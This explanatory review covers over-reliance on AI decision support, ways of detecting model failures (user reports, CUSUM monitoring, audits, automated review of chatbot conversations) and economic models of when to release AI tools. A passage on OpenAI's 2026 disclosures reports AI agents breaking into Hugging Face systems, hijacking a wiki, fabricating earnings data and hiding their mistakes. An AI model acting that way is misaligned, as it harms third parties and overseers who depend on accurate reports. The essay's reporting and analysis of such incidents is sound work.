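Explanations have done less than many developers hope. Ahn and colleagues showed some participants bar charts of the factors that mattered most to the AI, either in general or for the specific couple. Participants understood the charts easily, but neither kind reliably increased the weight they gave the AI's advice, and neither made their final predictions more accurate. Learning the outcomes increased reliance much more, but clearly improved accuracy in only one of the two experiments. A hospital could tell clinicians what happened to the patients an alert flagged, as long as it did not count prevented illnesses as false alarms.

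Developers can also present a model as unfinished. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 people, in which participants used an algorithm more in financial or healthcare tasks when it had a "learning" label. The label suits a model that improves with use, but it would encourage unwarranted reliance on a model that its developer seldom retrains.

There is less evidence on apologies, and some of the related research involves robots. In a study by Correia and colleagues, cited by Freel and colleagues, attempts to repair trust in a social robot, including explanations, largely failed when the robot's error had serious consequences. An apology alone also gives a doctor no new information about whether to believe the next alert.

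Among professionals in these studies, reliance recovered most clearly at Penda, where officers left fewer visits in red after coaching and improvements to the tool. This may have been due more to their managers' attention than to any new trust in the model.

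## How are failures noticed once people rely on the model?

Once users act on a model's advice, developers can learn about its mistakes when users notice them and object, or when someone compares the model's predictions with what later happened. Growing trust can weaken both methods, because users who rely on a model check it less carefully, and when they act on its warnings they change the outcomes that would have shown whether the warnings were right.

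### When professionals accept wrong advice

Over-reliance, often called automation bias, also includes missing a problem because the model did not flag it. Researchers usually study it by planting errors in a model's advice and recording how professionals respond.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers set the error rate, so the experiment shows how strongly a bad suggestion can mislead a radiologist but not how often this happens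 in practice.

Doctors trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

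Citing sources may make a language model's wrong answers more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

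Most of the harmful changes followed citations that seemed convincing. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer plausible may have read its sources more generously. Trusting apparent support is still understandable, and hard to train people out of, because it is usually informative. The model was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of physicians saw support in at least one source, and on 66% of the others.

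Explanations have not solved this either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

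Over-reliance can look rare if researchers count it as a share of all cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. In a trial of another pathology tool, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reported 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction in 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so its mistakes misled pathologists 10% of the time. The 10% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many of a model's mistakes its users will catch.

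### Correcting scores without finding the fault

Professionals can also be good at resisting wrong advice. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a model to help its child welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The model used county records to score risk from 1 to 20. When it rated the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. Because of a technical fault discovered later, some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the correct values, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

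De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. Workers took the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the cases that belonged in the highest risk category, compared with 58% of similar cases before the tool was introduced. But they did not always follow it, and they followed it less often when it had marked a case by mistake. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

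Hotline workers were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real risks.

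Part of this agreement may be artificial. The recalculated scores reflected some information that had changed after the call, such as who was identified as the perpetrator. If investigations led to some of those changes, the new scores would match workers' decisions better than they should. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

The hotline workers also had an advantage over the radiologists, who were looking at the same image as the supposed AI. The workers had heard the call, which the model did not use, and could look up the original records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later might be less able to judge a case without a score.

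The workers' overrides limited the harm from the fault, but apparently did not reveal it. The score measured only one of the things workers had to consider, so the county expected them to disagree with it sometimes, and no single disagreement was suspicious. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Someone who knew that a family had several earlier referrals would have been surprised to see a zero. But they also warn that workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records.

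Developers therefore cannot assume that users who correct errors will also report them. A user has to notice the error, attribute it to the model rather than to an unusual case, and take the time to report it. If users notice half of a model's failures, attribute half of those to the model, and report 40% of the failures they attribute to it, the developer hears about one failure in ten. Users are least likely to report the mistakes that convinced them, so the unreported failures are not a random sample.

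### Making user reports useful

Overrides can still give early warning if someone analyses them together. A sudden rise in overrides for families with long histories, for example, could have led the county to check how the model was using those histories. This works better if users say why they disagree.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) propose collecting failure reports in a structured way. A failure report is a user's short description of how or why a model failed in a particular case. It resembles a bug report for ordinary software, but developers have to treat it differently. One good bug report can be enough to locate faulty code, because it usually explains how to reproduce the problem and may include a record of what the program was doing when it failed. An AI model provides no such record, and many of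 its mistakes are isolated.

A single complaint that a smartwatch miscounted steps on a treadmill could have any cause, but fifty such complaints give the developers reason to test whether the model fails on treadmills. They can collect more treadmill data, measure how often the model fails on it, and add it to the training data if the pattern is real.

Thousands of written reports would take too long to read one by one, so Cabrera and colleagues built software that groups similar reports and helps developers find more cases of the same kind. In a test, paid volunteers described the mistakes of a model that detects whether people in photographs are wearing glasses. Ten AI practitioners then used the software to identify consistent failures, and retraining the model on more examples of those failures improved it. The practitioners thought the approach would work best where users can understand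 the input and see the model's output directly.

This limits its use in decision support, because users seldom learn which cases the model has missed. Writing a useful sentence also takes time in a busy clinic. Software can reduce the work by automatically attaching the inputs, model version, advice and final decision, so the user only has to explain what seemed wrong.

### Why outcomes can hide a failure

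Comparing predictions with outcomes does not depend on users noticing anything. But preventive treatment can hide a real deterioration in the model, just as it can make correct warnings look like false alarms. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a complication without preventive treatment, and treatment halves that risk. At first, doctors treat 50 of the patients. The complication develops in 20 of the untreated patients and 10 of the treated ones.

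| Period | True risk without treatment | Patients treated | Complications per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| Doctors come to trust the model | 40% | 90 | 22 |
| Patients then become sicker | 55% | 90 | about 30 |

As doctors come to trust the model, complications fall to 22, though its predictions are as accurate as before. Monitoring that accounts for this effect can prevent harmful retraining, according to work by Kim and others that El Arab and colleagues cite.

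Patients then become sicker, so their risk without treatment rises to 55% while the model still predicts 40%. Complications return to about 30 per 100, the same as when the model was new. This change is more dangerous than the last because a hospital that tracks only the complication rate will not notice that the model now underestimates the risk by 15 percentage points.

### Following the untreated patients

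In this example, the untreated patients show what happened. Of those with a predicted risk of 40%, 40% develop the complication in the first two periods and 55% in the third, regardless of how many other patients doctors treat. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a method based on this idea in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*.

The method leaves out patients who received the extra treatment and compares the others only with patients who had the same predicted risk. Matching on predicted risk is necessary because doctors mostly treat patients with high scores. As doctors trust the model more, the untreated group contains fewer high-risk patients and its average complication rate falls, even if the model has not changed.

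The software then adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes. In a simplified version, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.8 to the total if the complication occurs and subtracts 0.2 if it does not. If the predicted risks are accurate, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If the true risk has risen to 30%, each patient adds an average of 0.1, so the total grows by about 10 for every 100 patients. Nobody knows when the model will begin to deteriorate, so the software calculates a total from every possible starting point and uses the one furthest from zero. Statisticians call this method a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

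The software raises an alarm when the largest total passes a limit. It sets the limit by simulating outcomes for the same patients many times, assuming nothing has changed, and recording how large the total becomes by chance. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues aimed for a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The method also needs an initial period in which the model's performance is stable. When this period was too short, false alarms were more frequent than intended.

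Doctors choose whom to leave untreated, so the method needs one of two assumptions about how they choose. The simpler one is that their decisions depend only on the model's prediction and other recorded information that the monitoring takes into account. If so, the outcomes of untreated patients can be used to estimate what would have happened to similar treated patients without treatment.

Monitoring can also work when doctors use information that is missing from the records, such as how ill someone looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors treat the patients who look sickest, so the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a true risk of 35%. If that figure later rises to 50%, the risk for everyone with the same score has risen by 15 points. The monitor's risk estimates are 5 points too low both before and after the rise, so it still measures the change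 correctly.

The bias may not stay constant if doctors begin to distrust the model. They might pay more attention to how patients look and treat more of those whose risk the model now underestimates. The patients they leave untreated would then be healthier, which would partly hide the deterioration. In the worst simulation, doctors changed their behaviour at the moment the model deteriorated, and the chance of detecting the deterioration dropped by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. A gradual change in behaviour seems more plausible, and the simulations suggest that it would hinder detection less if it came later.

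### How too much trust delays the alarm

Feng and colleagues also simulated doctors with three levels of trust in the model. Doctors with no trust ignored the model's predictions when deciding whom to treat. Those with well-calibrated trust treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, such as 70% of those with a predicted risk of 70%. Doctors who trusted the model too much treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it.

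When the model got worse mainly for the highest-risk patients, more trust substantially delayed the alarm, because the over-trusting doctors treated almost all of those patients and left very few untreated whose outcomes could reveal the problem. When the model got worse for low-risk and high-risk patients equally, trust made little difference and may even have shortened the delay, because the untreated group then included more of the low-risk patients for whom the predictions had become wrong.

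The researchers then applied the method to old records from 2,434 patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They had trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as treated if they had received at least two preventive drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019, with a limit that allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The total started to rise in May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, but did not trigger an alarm until late that year. The hospital had changed how it gave the drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery, and the virus had affected many people's health. An alarm does not show which of these changes caused it, so someone still has to investigate.

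When the researchers retrained the model after every ten patients, the method detected no loss of calibration. They used separate records for retraining and monitoring, since using the same records for both would have undermined the test. The retrained model's AUC was only 0.63, so it was poor at telling which patients would be sick, even though its predicted risks could match the average results well. The absence of a calibration alarm therefore does not mean that a model is useful.

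Retraining can also delay an alarm, by a median of 80 patients in a simulation with a large change in patients' risks. When the change was smaller, the retrained model often recovered before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm, which is usually what a hospital would want.

### How many cases does it take?

Even if a hospital eventually learns about every failure, a small deterioration takes time to detect. Suppose a model's failure rate rises from 2% to 3%. In 1,500 cases, the hospital should expect 30 failures at the old rate and 45 at the new one, but the actual counts will vary by chance. If it investigates whenever it counts 40 or more, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 50 cases a day, 1,500 cases take a month, during which the higher rate causes about 15 extra failures.

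If users report only a tenth of failures, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% raises the reported rate from 0.2% to 0.3%. The hospital then needs 15,000 cases to expect 30 reports at the old rate and 45 at the new one. Detection therefore takes ten months instead of one, and about 150 extra failures occur in that time instead of 15.

This also assumes that users keep reporting the same share of failures. If they come to trust the model and report only one failure in 15, a 3% failure rate produces reports in 0.2% of cases, exactly as before. No number of additional cases would then reveal the change. (The opposite can happen after a well-publicised mistake, when people start reporting problems they would once have ignored.)

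Large failures are much easier to detect. If the rate rose from 2% to 6%, about 150 fully recorded cases would give a similar chance of noticing. But hospitals have to monitor for years, and a 5% chance of a false alarm each month becomes a more than 40% chance of at least one over a year. A higher alarm limit would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. A cumulative sum can save time because it does not wait for the end of each month, but no method can use outcomes that have not happened yet, so if a missed cancer takes a year to appear, that year is part of the detection delay.

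### Looking for failures directly

To depend less on users, hospitals can do what Feng and colleagues suggest and withhold the model's recommendations for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. As at Penda, the model would still run for these patients, with its output hidden. Doctors will treat some of them anyway, but probably fewer than if they had seen a high score, so the hospital can learn what happens to high-risk patients whom it would otherwise almost always treat. The main drawback is that these patients lose any benefit the tool provides. Keeping the group small limits this loss but also slows the collection of evidence. At 50 cases a day, a group of 5% would take about 600 days to reach 1,500 patients.

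Random audits leave everyone's access to the tool unchanged. Experts review a sample of cases, preferably before seeing the model's advice, and then judge whether that advice was right. Auditing a tenth of all cases finds about a tenth of the failures, so detecting the rise from 2% to 3% would still take ten months. But the hospital decides how many cases to audit, so the number doesn't fall when users become complacent. Audits can also find cases that both the model and its users missed.

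Audits can also help a hospital interpret its users' reports. If experts find 20 failures in a random sample and users had reported only two of them, the hospital can estimate that users report about 10% of failures, although with so few cases the true share could easily be several times higher or lower. Repeating the audit shows whether that share is falling. The main limits are experts' time and their own mistakes, which are more likely if they see only the notes and not the patient.

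Automated review can cover far more cases. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to examine ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user has become frustrated, upset or discouraged. The models look for something ChatGPT did that might explain the change, and the software then groups similar problems. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

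In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for code to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained. Models used as reviewers also found some problems that users did not seem to have noticed. More capable reviewers found more real problems and raised fewer false alarms, so this monitoring should improve as models do.

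The doubled risk of a violation when a user's mood worsens is useful for deciding which conversations to examine first, but most violations may still occur in other conversations. If moods worsen in 5% of conversations, those conversations contain only about 10% of the violations. This is a particular problem in decision support, where the user who reacts to the advice is not the person it affects. In an example from Sheahan, ChatGPT helped someone write a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in scams. The system flagged the conversation because the messages expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. It might have missed someone calmly preparing the same message. A wrong recommendation that pleases a doctor could also be missed, unless the software also reviews a random sample of conversations.

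### What hospitals are known to do

In their review, El Arab and colleagues found eighteen studies, but only a few examined monitoring in live use. Most of the eighteen came from high-income countries, and many concerned radiology. None was a trial testing whether one way of monitoring leads to better care than another. Hospitals may do more monitoring than this suggests, because the review did not search regulators' databases or companies' internal reports. But in one of the included studies, Hwang and colleagues found that hospitals reported substantially different monitoring practices.

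The more thorough examples combine several kinds of evidence. Thomas and colleagues describe a service in which consultants gave cases a second reading and staff tracked returning patients, which can reveal diagnoses that both the model and its users missed. Staff then looked for the causes of the failures they found. Cook and colleagues monitored how often people used a tool, whether images reached it correctly, how often it failed and what users thought of it. Their findings led to changes in how the hospital sent images to the tool and to the replacement of a model.

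Overall accuracy can conceal important changes. Rohren and colleagues found that false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer, and also recorded a probable case of automation bias. In a study by Chi and colleagues, predicted risks became less accurate while the model still ranked patients by risk about as well, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, could have missed the problem.

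Monitoring also requires someone with authority to act on warnings. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was most useful when a hospital had decided who would investigate a warning and what they could do in response, such as recalibrating the model or asking a second person to check its output. Staffing, contracts and trouble linking data made this harder for some organisations than for others.

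### From noticing an incident to disclosing it

An incident report, which records one serious event in detail, can reveal a kind of failure that nobody was measuring, but it is a poor way to estimate how often failures happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reporting systems rely too much on public information, which leaves out users' prompts, the model's written reasoning and its browsing history. These records can be sensitive, but without them investigators may be unable to learn why an AI agent, a model that acts on its own, did something harmful.

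OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show that a company can know about an event without recognising that it should be public. In July, its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI treated this as a security breach and disclosed it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. It did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, because it considered this another example of misbehaviour it had already described, and the episode became public only through a report by others. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company then acknowledged that neither it nor other AI developers had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

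On 16 September, OpenAI published six more incidents and a new disclosure process. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, can take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders. The process is voluntary in the United States, while EU law sets deadlines for serious incidents (Fortune, 2026).

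According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, all six incidents occurred during training or evaluation. They involved autonomous work more than advice to a professional, but some would also be serious in decision support. In one, a model made up a company's earnings data when it could not find them. In others, models tried to hide their mistakes, which makes errors harder for users and automated reviewers to detect.

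The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about eleven months before OpenAI published it. A month after the new process began, the company disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The new deadlines can shorten the time between noticing an incident and publishing it, but not the time it takes to notice. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that models had advanced faster than the company expected and that it could also improve some things internally. OpenAI said it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch these incidents.

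## When is releasing now better than waiting?

Economists have built simple models for weighing what developers learn from live use against the harm and lost trust it can cause. The examples below show which facts the release decision depends on and how sensitive it is to each. Their numbers are invented, so a hospital cannot use them to decide when to release a particular tool.

### A release that can be withdrawn

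In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), the economist Joshua Gans models a planner who decides, on behalf of society, how widely people should use a new AI tool in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. The planner puts the probability that the tool is harmful at μ, in which case full use also causes damage d per period, which is greater than b. Second-period results count for a little less than first-period results, so the planner multiplies them by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1.

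"Harmful" here means harmful on balance. A sepsis alert that makes some mistakes but saves more patients than it hurts counts as harmless.

Suppose that b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If nobody could learn from using the tool, the planner should release it only when the benefit b exceeds the expected damage μd, so the probability of harm μ must be below b/d, or 25%.

Learning raises this limit. Gans assumes that if the tool is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of people who use it, so full release is certain to expose the harm. If the planner can reverse the release, a harmful tool is withdrawn after one period and a harmless one stays in use. Full release is then worth

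(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first part is the expected result in the first period. The second part is the later benefit, which arrives only if the tool is harmless. Never releasing the tool is worth 0, so release pays when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which does not follow from the value he is maximising. It would put the limit in this example at 61%, although release already loses 0.55 when the probability of harm is 50%.)

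With the numbers above, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. At a 35% probability of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.40 in the first period, because 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.40. The expected gain in the second period is 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, so release is worth 0.185 overall despite the expected loss at first.

Learning from deployment is a reason to release early, but a limited one. The formula implies that learning can raise the acceptable probability of harm by a factor of at most 1 + δ, which is less than double. If a harmful tool did 20 times as much damage as a harmless one did good, the acceptable probability would rise only from 5% to 9%.

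The argument is stronger if the trial is short compared with the period of use that follows. A hospital might try a tool for three months and then keep it for years. If the second period counted five times as much as the first, the limit in the original example would rise to 67%.

Gans's assumptions also make small releases look bad. Suppose a fifth of people use the tool in the first period, and nothing goes wrong. The planner's estimate of the probability of harm falls from 35% to 30%, which is still too high to continue. The trial has therefore exposed people to expected harm without changing the planner's decision. In this example, a partial release is better than none only if it reaches at least about two-thirds of people.

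This happens because Gans assumes that the planner learns the same amount from every additional user, when in practice later cases usually add less information. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this and find that a limited release, which they call beta testing, is best when the risk is high. If releasing to 10% of people were enough to reveal the harm in Gans's example, the expected first-period loss would fall from 0.40 to 0.04, and the total value would rise from 0.185 to 0.545.

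When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, many people thought it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. The researchers now point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model. Gans also recommended small-scale experiments in his commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), though that advice fits Guerreiro and colleagues' assumptions better than his own.

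### When there is no going back

Gans also considers a release that the planner cannot reverse. Everyone who uses the tool in the first period has to keep using it in the second, even if it proves harmful. Let x be the share of people who use it in the first period. If the planner would extend the tool to everyone after a first period without signs of harm, the release is worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

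The first part is what the planner would expect without learning anything. The second part is the value of the warning that early users provide. It grows with x because more people are early users, but the warning protects only the remaining 1 − x of people, who have not started yet, so it comes too late to help anyone if everyone starts at once.

The value is highest when its slope with respect to x is zero:

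b − μd + δμ(d − b)(1 − 2x) = 0

This gives

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

At a 20% probability of harm, the best first release covers about 69% of people. (The draft's printed formula gives 94%, which again does not follow from its objective.)

At 35%, the planner should not release the tool at all. An uneventful first period would justify extending it to everyone only if at least 38% of people had used it. Even the best release that large has an expected loss of 0.29. A smaller release also has an expected loss, and it cannot change what the planner does next.

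The table shows the share of people who should use the tool in the first period.

| Probability of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning, reversible release | Learning, irreversible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| 20% | Everyone | Everyone | 69% |
| 27% | Nobody | Everyone | 45% |
| 35% | Nobody | Everyone | Nobody |
| 45% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When release is irreversible, the chance to learn can lead the planner to give the tool to fewer people or to more. At 20%, it is a reason to hold some people back, while at 27% it is a reason to let some people start using a tool the planner would otherwise have rejected.

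Most decision support falls between the two cases. A hospital can switch off an alert in minutes, but staff may have come to depend on it, as they had with Epic's sepsis model. If the probability of harm is 35%, a 20% chance that the hospital could not withdraw a harmful tool is enough to make full release no longer worthwhile.

Withdrawing a tool also does not help the people it has already harmed. Gans's calculation includes their losses in the first period's damage, so "reversible" refers only to what happens afterwards.

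### Can testing find the harm first?

So far, the planner has had to release the tool to learn anything. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes instead that harm comes to light at a rate that depends only on time. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a powerful new technology, which may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each month without a disaster makes one less likely, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

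If society can learn about a technology's risks by waiting, without using it widely, it should begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, move slowly, and speed up once it is fairly sure that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this kind of learning for simplicity, but defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many potential misuses before a technology is in wide use.

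They also find that if the potential damage is large, faster technical progress eventually justifies slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid progress also means that most of the benefits come later, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning", and it is easy to add to his example. Suppose the planner spends the first period testing the tool without releasing it, and testing has a probability λ of exposing the harm if there is any. The planner then releases the tool if testing has found nothing. Waiting is worth

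δ[(1 − μλ)b − μ(1 − λ)d]

The first term is the benefit the planner receives unless testing finds harm, and the second is the damage from harm that testing misses. At a 35% probability of harm, the value of waiting equals the 0.185 from immediate release when λ, the share of harms that testing would reveal, is about 58%. Waiting is better if λ is higher than that.

Testing has to be more thorough to justify waiting when the tool already looks fairly safe, because the delay gives up more expected benefit. In this example, if the probability of harm is 30%, testing would have to reveal 75% of harms. If the probability is below 25%, even perfect testing does not justify the delay, because release is expected to do more good than harm from the start.

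Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman largely about whether testing before release can reveal a tool's harms, and that depends on the kind of harm. A silent trial exposed the kidney model's problem with image files within months, but no silent trial could have shown that clinical officers in Nairobi would ignore sound advice. Gans expects testing to work well for drugs and physical products, but less well when a tool's effects depend on how people respond to it.

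*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, points out that a pause is useful only if somebody learns something during it. The same standard should apply to releases. Guerreiro and colleagues quote an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the only appropriate way to address the risks of AI was to "ship product and learn". This is plainly wrong for failures that testing could have found.

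Developers can use different methods for different harms. Suppose a silent trial has a 50% chance of exposing any harm that exists, and it finds none. The probability of harm then falls from 35% to 21%, which is low enough to justify release even without further learning. Any remaining harms will mostly be kinds that silent trials cannot detect, so the developer should look for those in particular once people start using the tool.

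### Users who do not come back

Gans assumes that the same users remain in the second period. In practice, some will give up on the tool after its early mistakes, even if it is helpful on balance. His paper does not cover this, but a simple extension can, by assuming that only a share r of users remain. At a 35% probability of harm, the later gain then falls from 0.585 to 0.585r, while the early loss is still 0.40. Release is better than never releasing only if r exceeds about 0.68, so losing a third of the users would make it a mistake.

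The size of this loss is uncertain. Near the end of the betting game, people who had seen five confident errors were still betting about a fifth less than the control group. If clinicians' reliance fell by as much and did not recover, release would be worth only 0.068. Testing would then have to reveal only 45% of harms, rather than 58%, for waiting to be the better choice. This assumes that people who first use the tool after testing do not abandon it in the same way.

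Computer scientists have studied the loss of users in more detail, mostly for websites. They start from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. She should try each machine often enough to find a good one, and then mostly stick with it. Unlike the gambler, who loses only one turn on a disappointing pull, a website that makes a disappointing recommendation may also lose every later visit from that user.

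Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, add the possibility that users leave for good. In their model, a website recommends articles to each user one at a time. A user who clicks stays for another recommendation, and one who does not click may leave. Users belong to different types, which the website cannot see. The paper's example has two types of user and two categories of article, and anyone who does not click leaves at once. The table gives the chance of a click.

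| | Type X (40% of users) | Type Y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

Category 1 gets a click from 36.8% of users on the first recommendation, and category 2 from 39.4%. A user who clicks with probability p clicks p/(1 − p) times on average before leaving. Always recommending category 1 therefore brings an average of 0.633 clicks per user, and always recommending category 2 brings 0.650.

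The best policy is to recommend category 2 six times, then category 1 from the seventh article onwards. Showing category 1 early would help the website identify a user's type, because the two types respond very differently to it, but it would drive away 26 more users in every 1,000 on the first recommendation alone. Users who are still there by the seventh article are slightly more likely to be type X, and type X users stay longer with category 1.

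Only about one user in 270 gets that far, and switching gains fewer than two clicks per 100,000 users. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the example to prove that no single category is best for everyone. It also shows that a website may gain little from learning about its users when they leave after any mistake.

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) considers a company that wants to send its customers as many emails as possible, but each customer has a hidden limit and unsubscribes for good if the company exceeds it. The paper proves that if each customer's limit is fixed, and the company knows how limits vary across customers, it should choose one number of emails and never change it, rather than start low and raise the number gradually.

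Suppose 100 hospital nurses will tolerate different numbers of alerts per shift, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and will permanently stop reading alerts if they receive more than their limit. Suppose also that every alert they read is equally valuable. With five alerts per shift, 50 nurses keep reading, and together they read 250 alerts per shift. Sending more or fewer than five lowers that total.

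Now suppose the hospital starts with three alerts and moves to five on the second shift. On the first shift, 70 nurses read 210 alerts, 40 fewer than if the hospital had started with five. From the second shift on, the same 50 nurses remain as if it had started with five, so the cautious start delays some departures without preventing any.

In this example, the best policy makes half the nurses stop reading alerts, but the total leaves out what happens to their patients. A website no longer has to serve the customers it loses, whereas a hospital still has to care for these patients. The hospital would therefore have good reason to choose a policy that makes fewer nurses stop reading alerts, even if it scores worse in this kind of calculation.

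Real users often forgive a bad experience. Johari and Schmit also study "soft" abandonment, in which a user may stay after one. The company should experiment until it is reasonably confident about that user's limit, then settle on a fixed policy. In *Sequential Choice Bandits with Feedback for Personalizing users' experience* (2021), each user starts with a budget of patience, loses one unit after each bad experience, and leaves when none remains.

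Clinicians seem to have tolerated repeated mistakes from the TREWS sepsis alert, since they kept using it despite frequent false alarms. A developer who knows that users will tolerate several mistakes can release the model and learn from the first few, but should learn as much as possible before release if a single serious mistake is expected to end the trial.

Developers can also learn from one user to the next. Johari and Schmit show that a company that does not know how customers' limits vary can try different settings on successive customers and gradually approach the best one. A hospital could similarly try different settings on successive wards, though the first wards would bear most of the harm from poor settings and later ones would get most of the benefit.

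All three papers treat continued use or a click as success. This is reasonable for a newsletter, but a doctor who keeps using a tool may be following bad advice. Users are right to leave a harmful tool, and developers should fix it before trying to win them back.

### What does a quiet first period prove?

Gans assumes that "no news is good news" and that full release is certain to reveal any harm before the planner has to decide again. Both assumptions favour early release, but they are doubtful for high-stakes tools because harm can appear late, be hidden by treatment or go unreported.

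Suppose full release would expose a harmful tool in time with probability s. At a 35% probability of harm, full release is worth 0.945s − 0.76, which is positive only if s is above about 80%. A hospital should therefore release this tool to learn from it if it would discover every harmful tool within the trial period, but not if it would discover only two-thirds of them.

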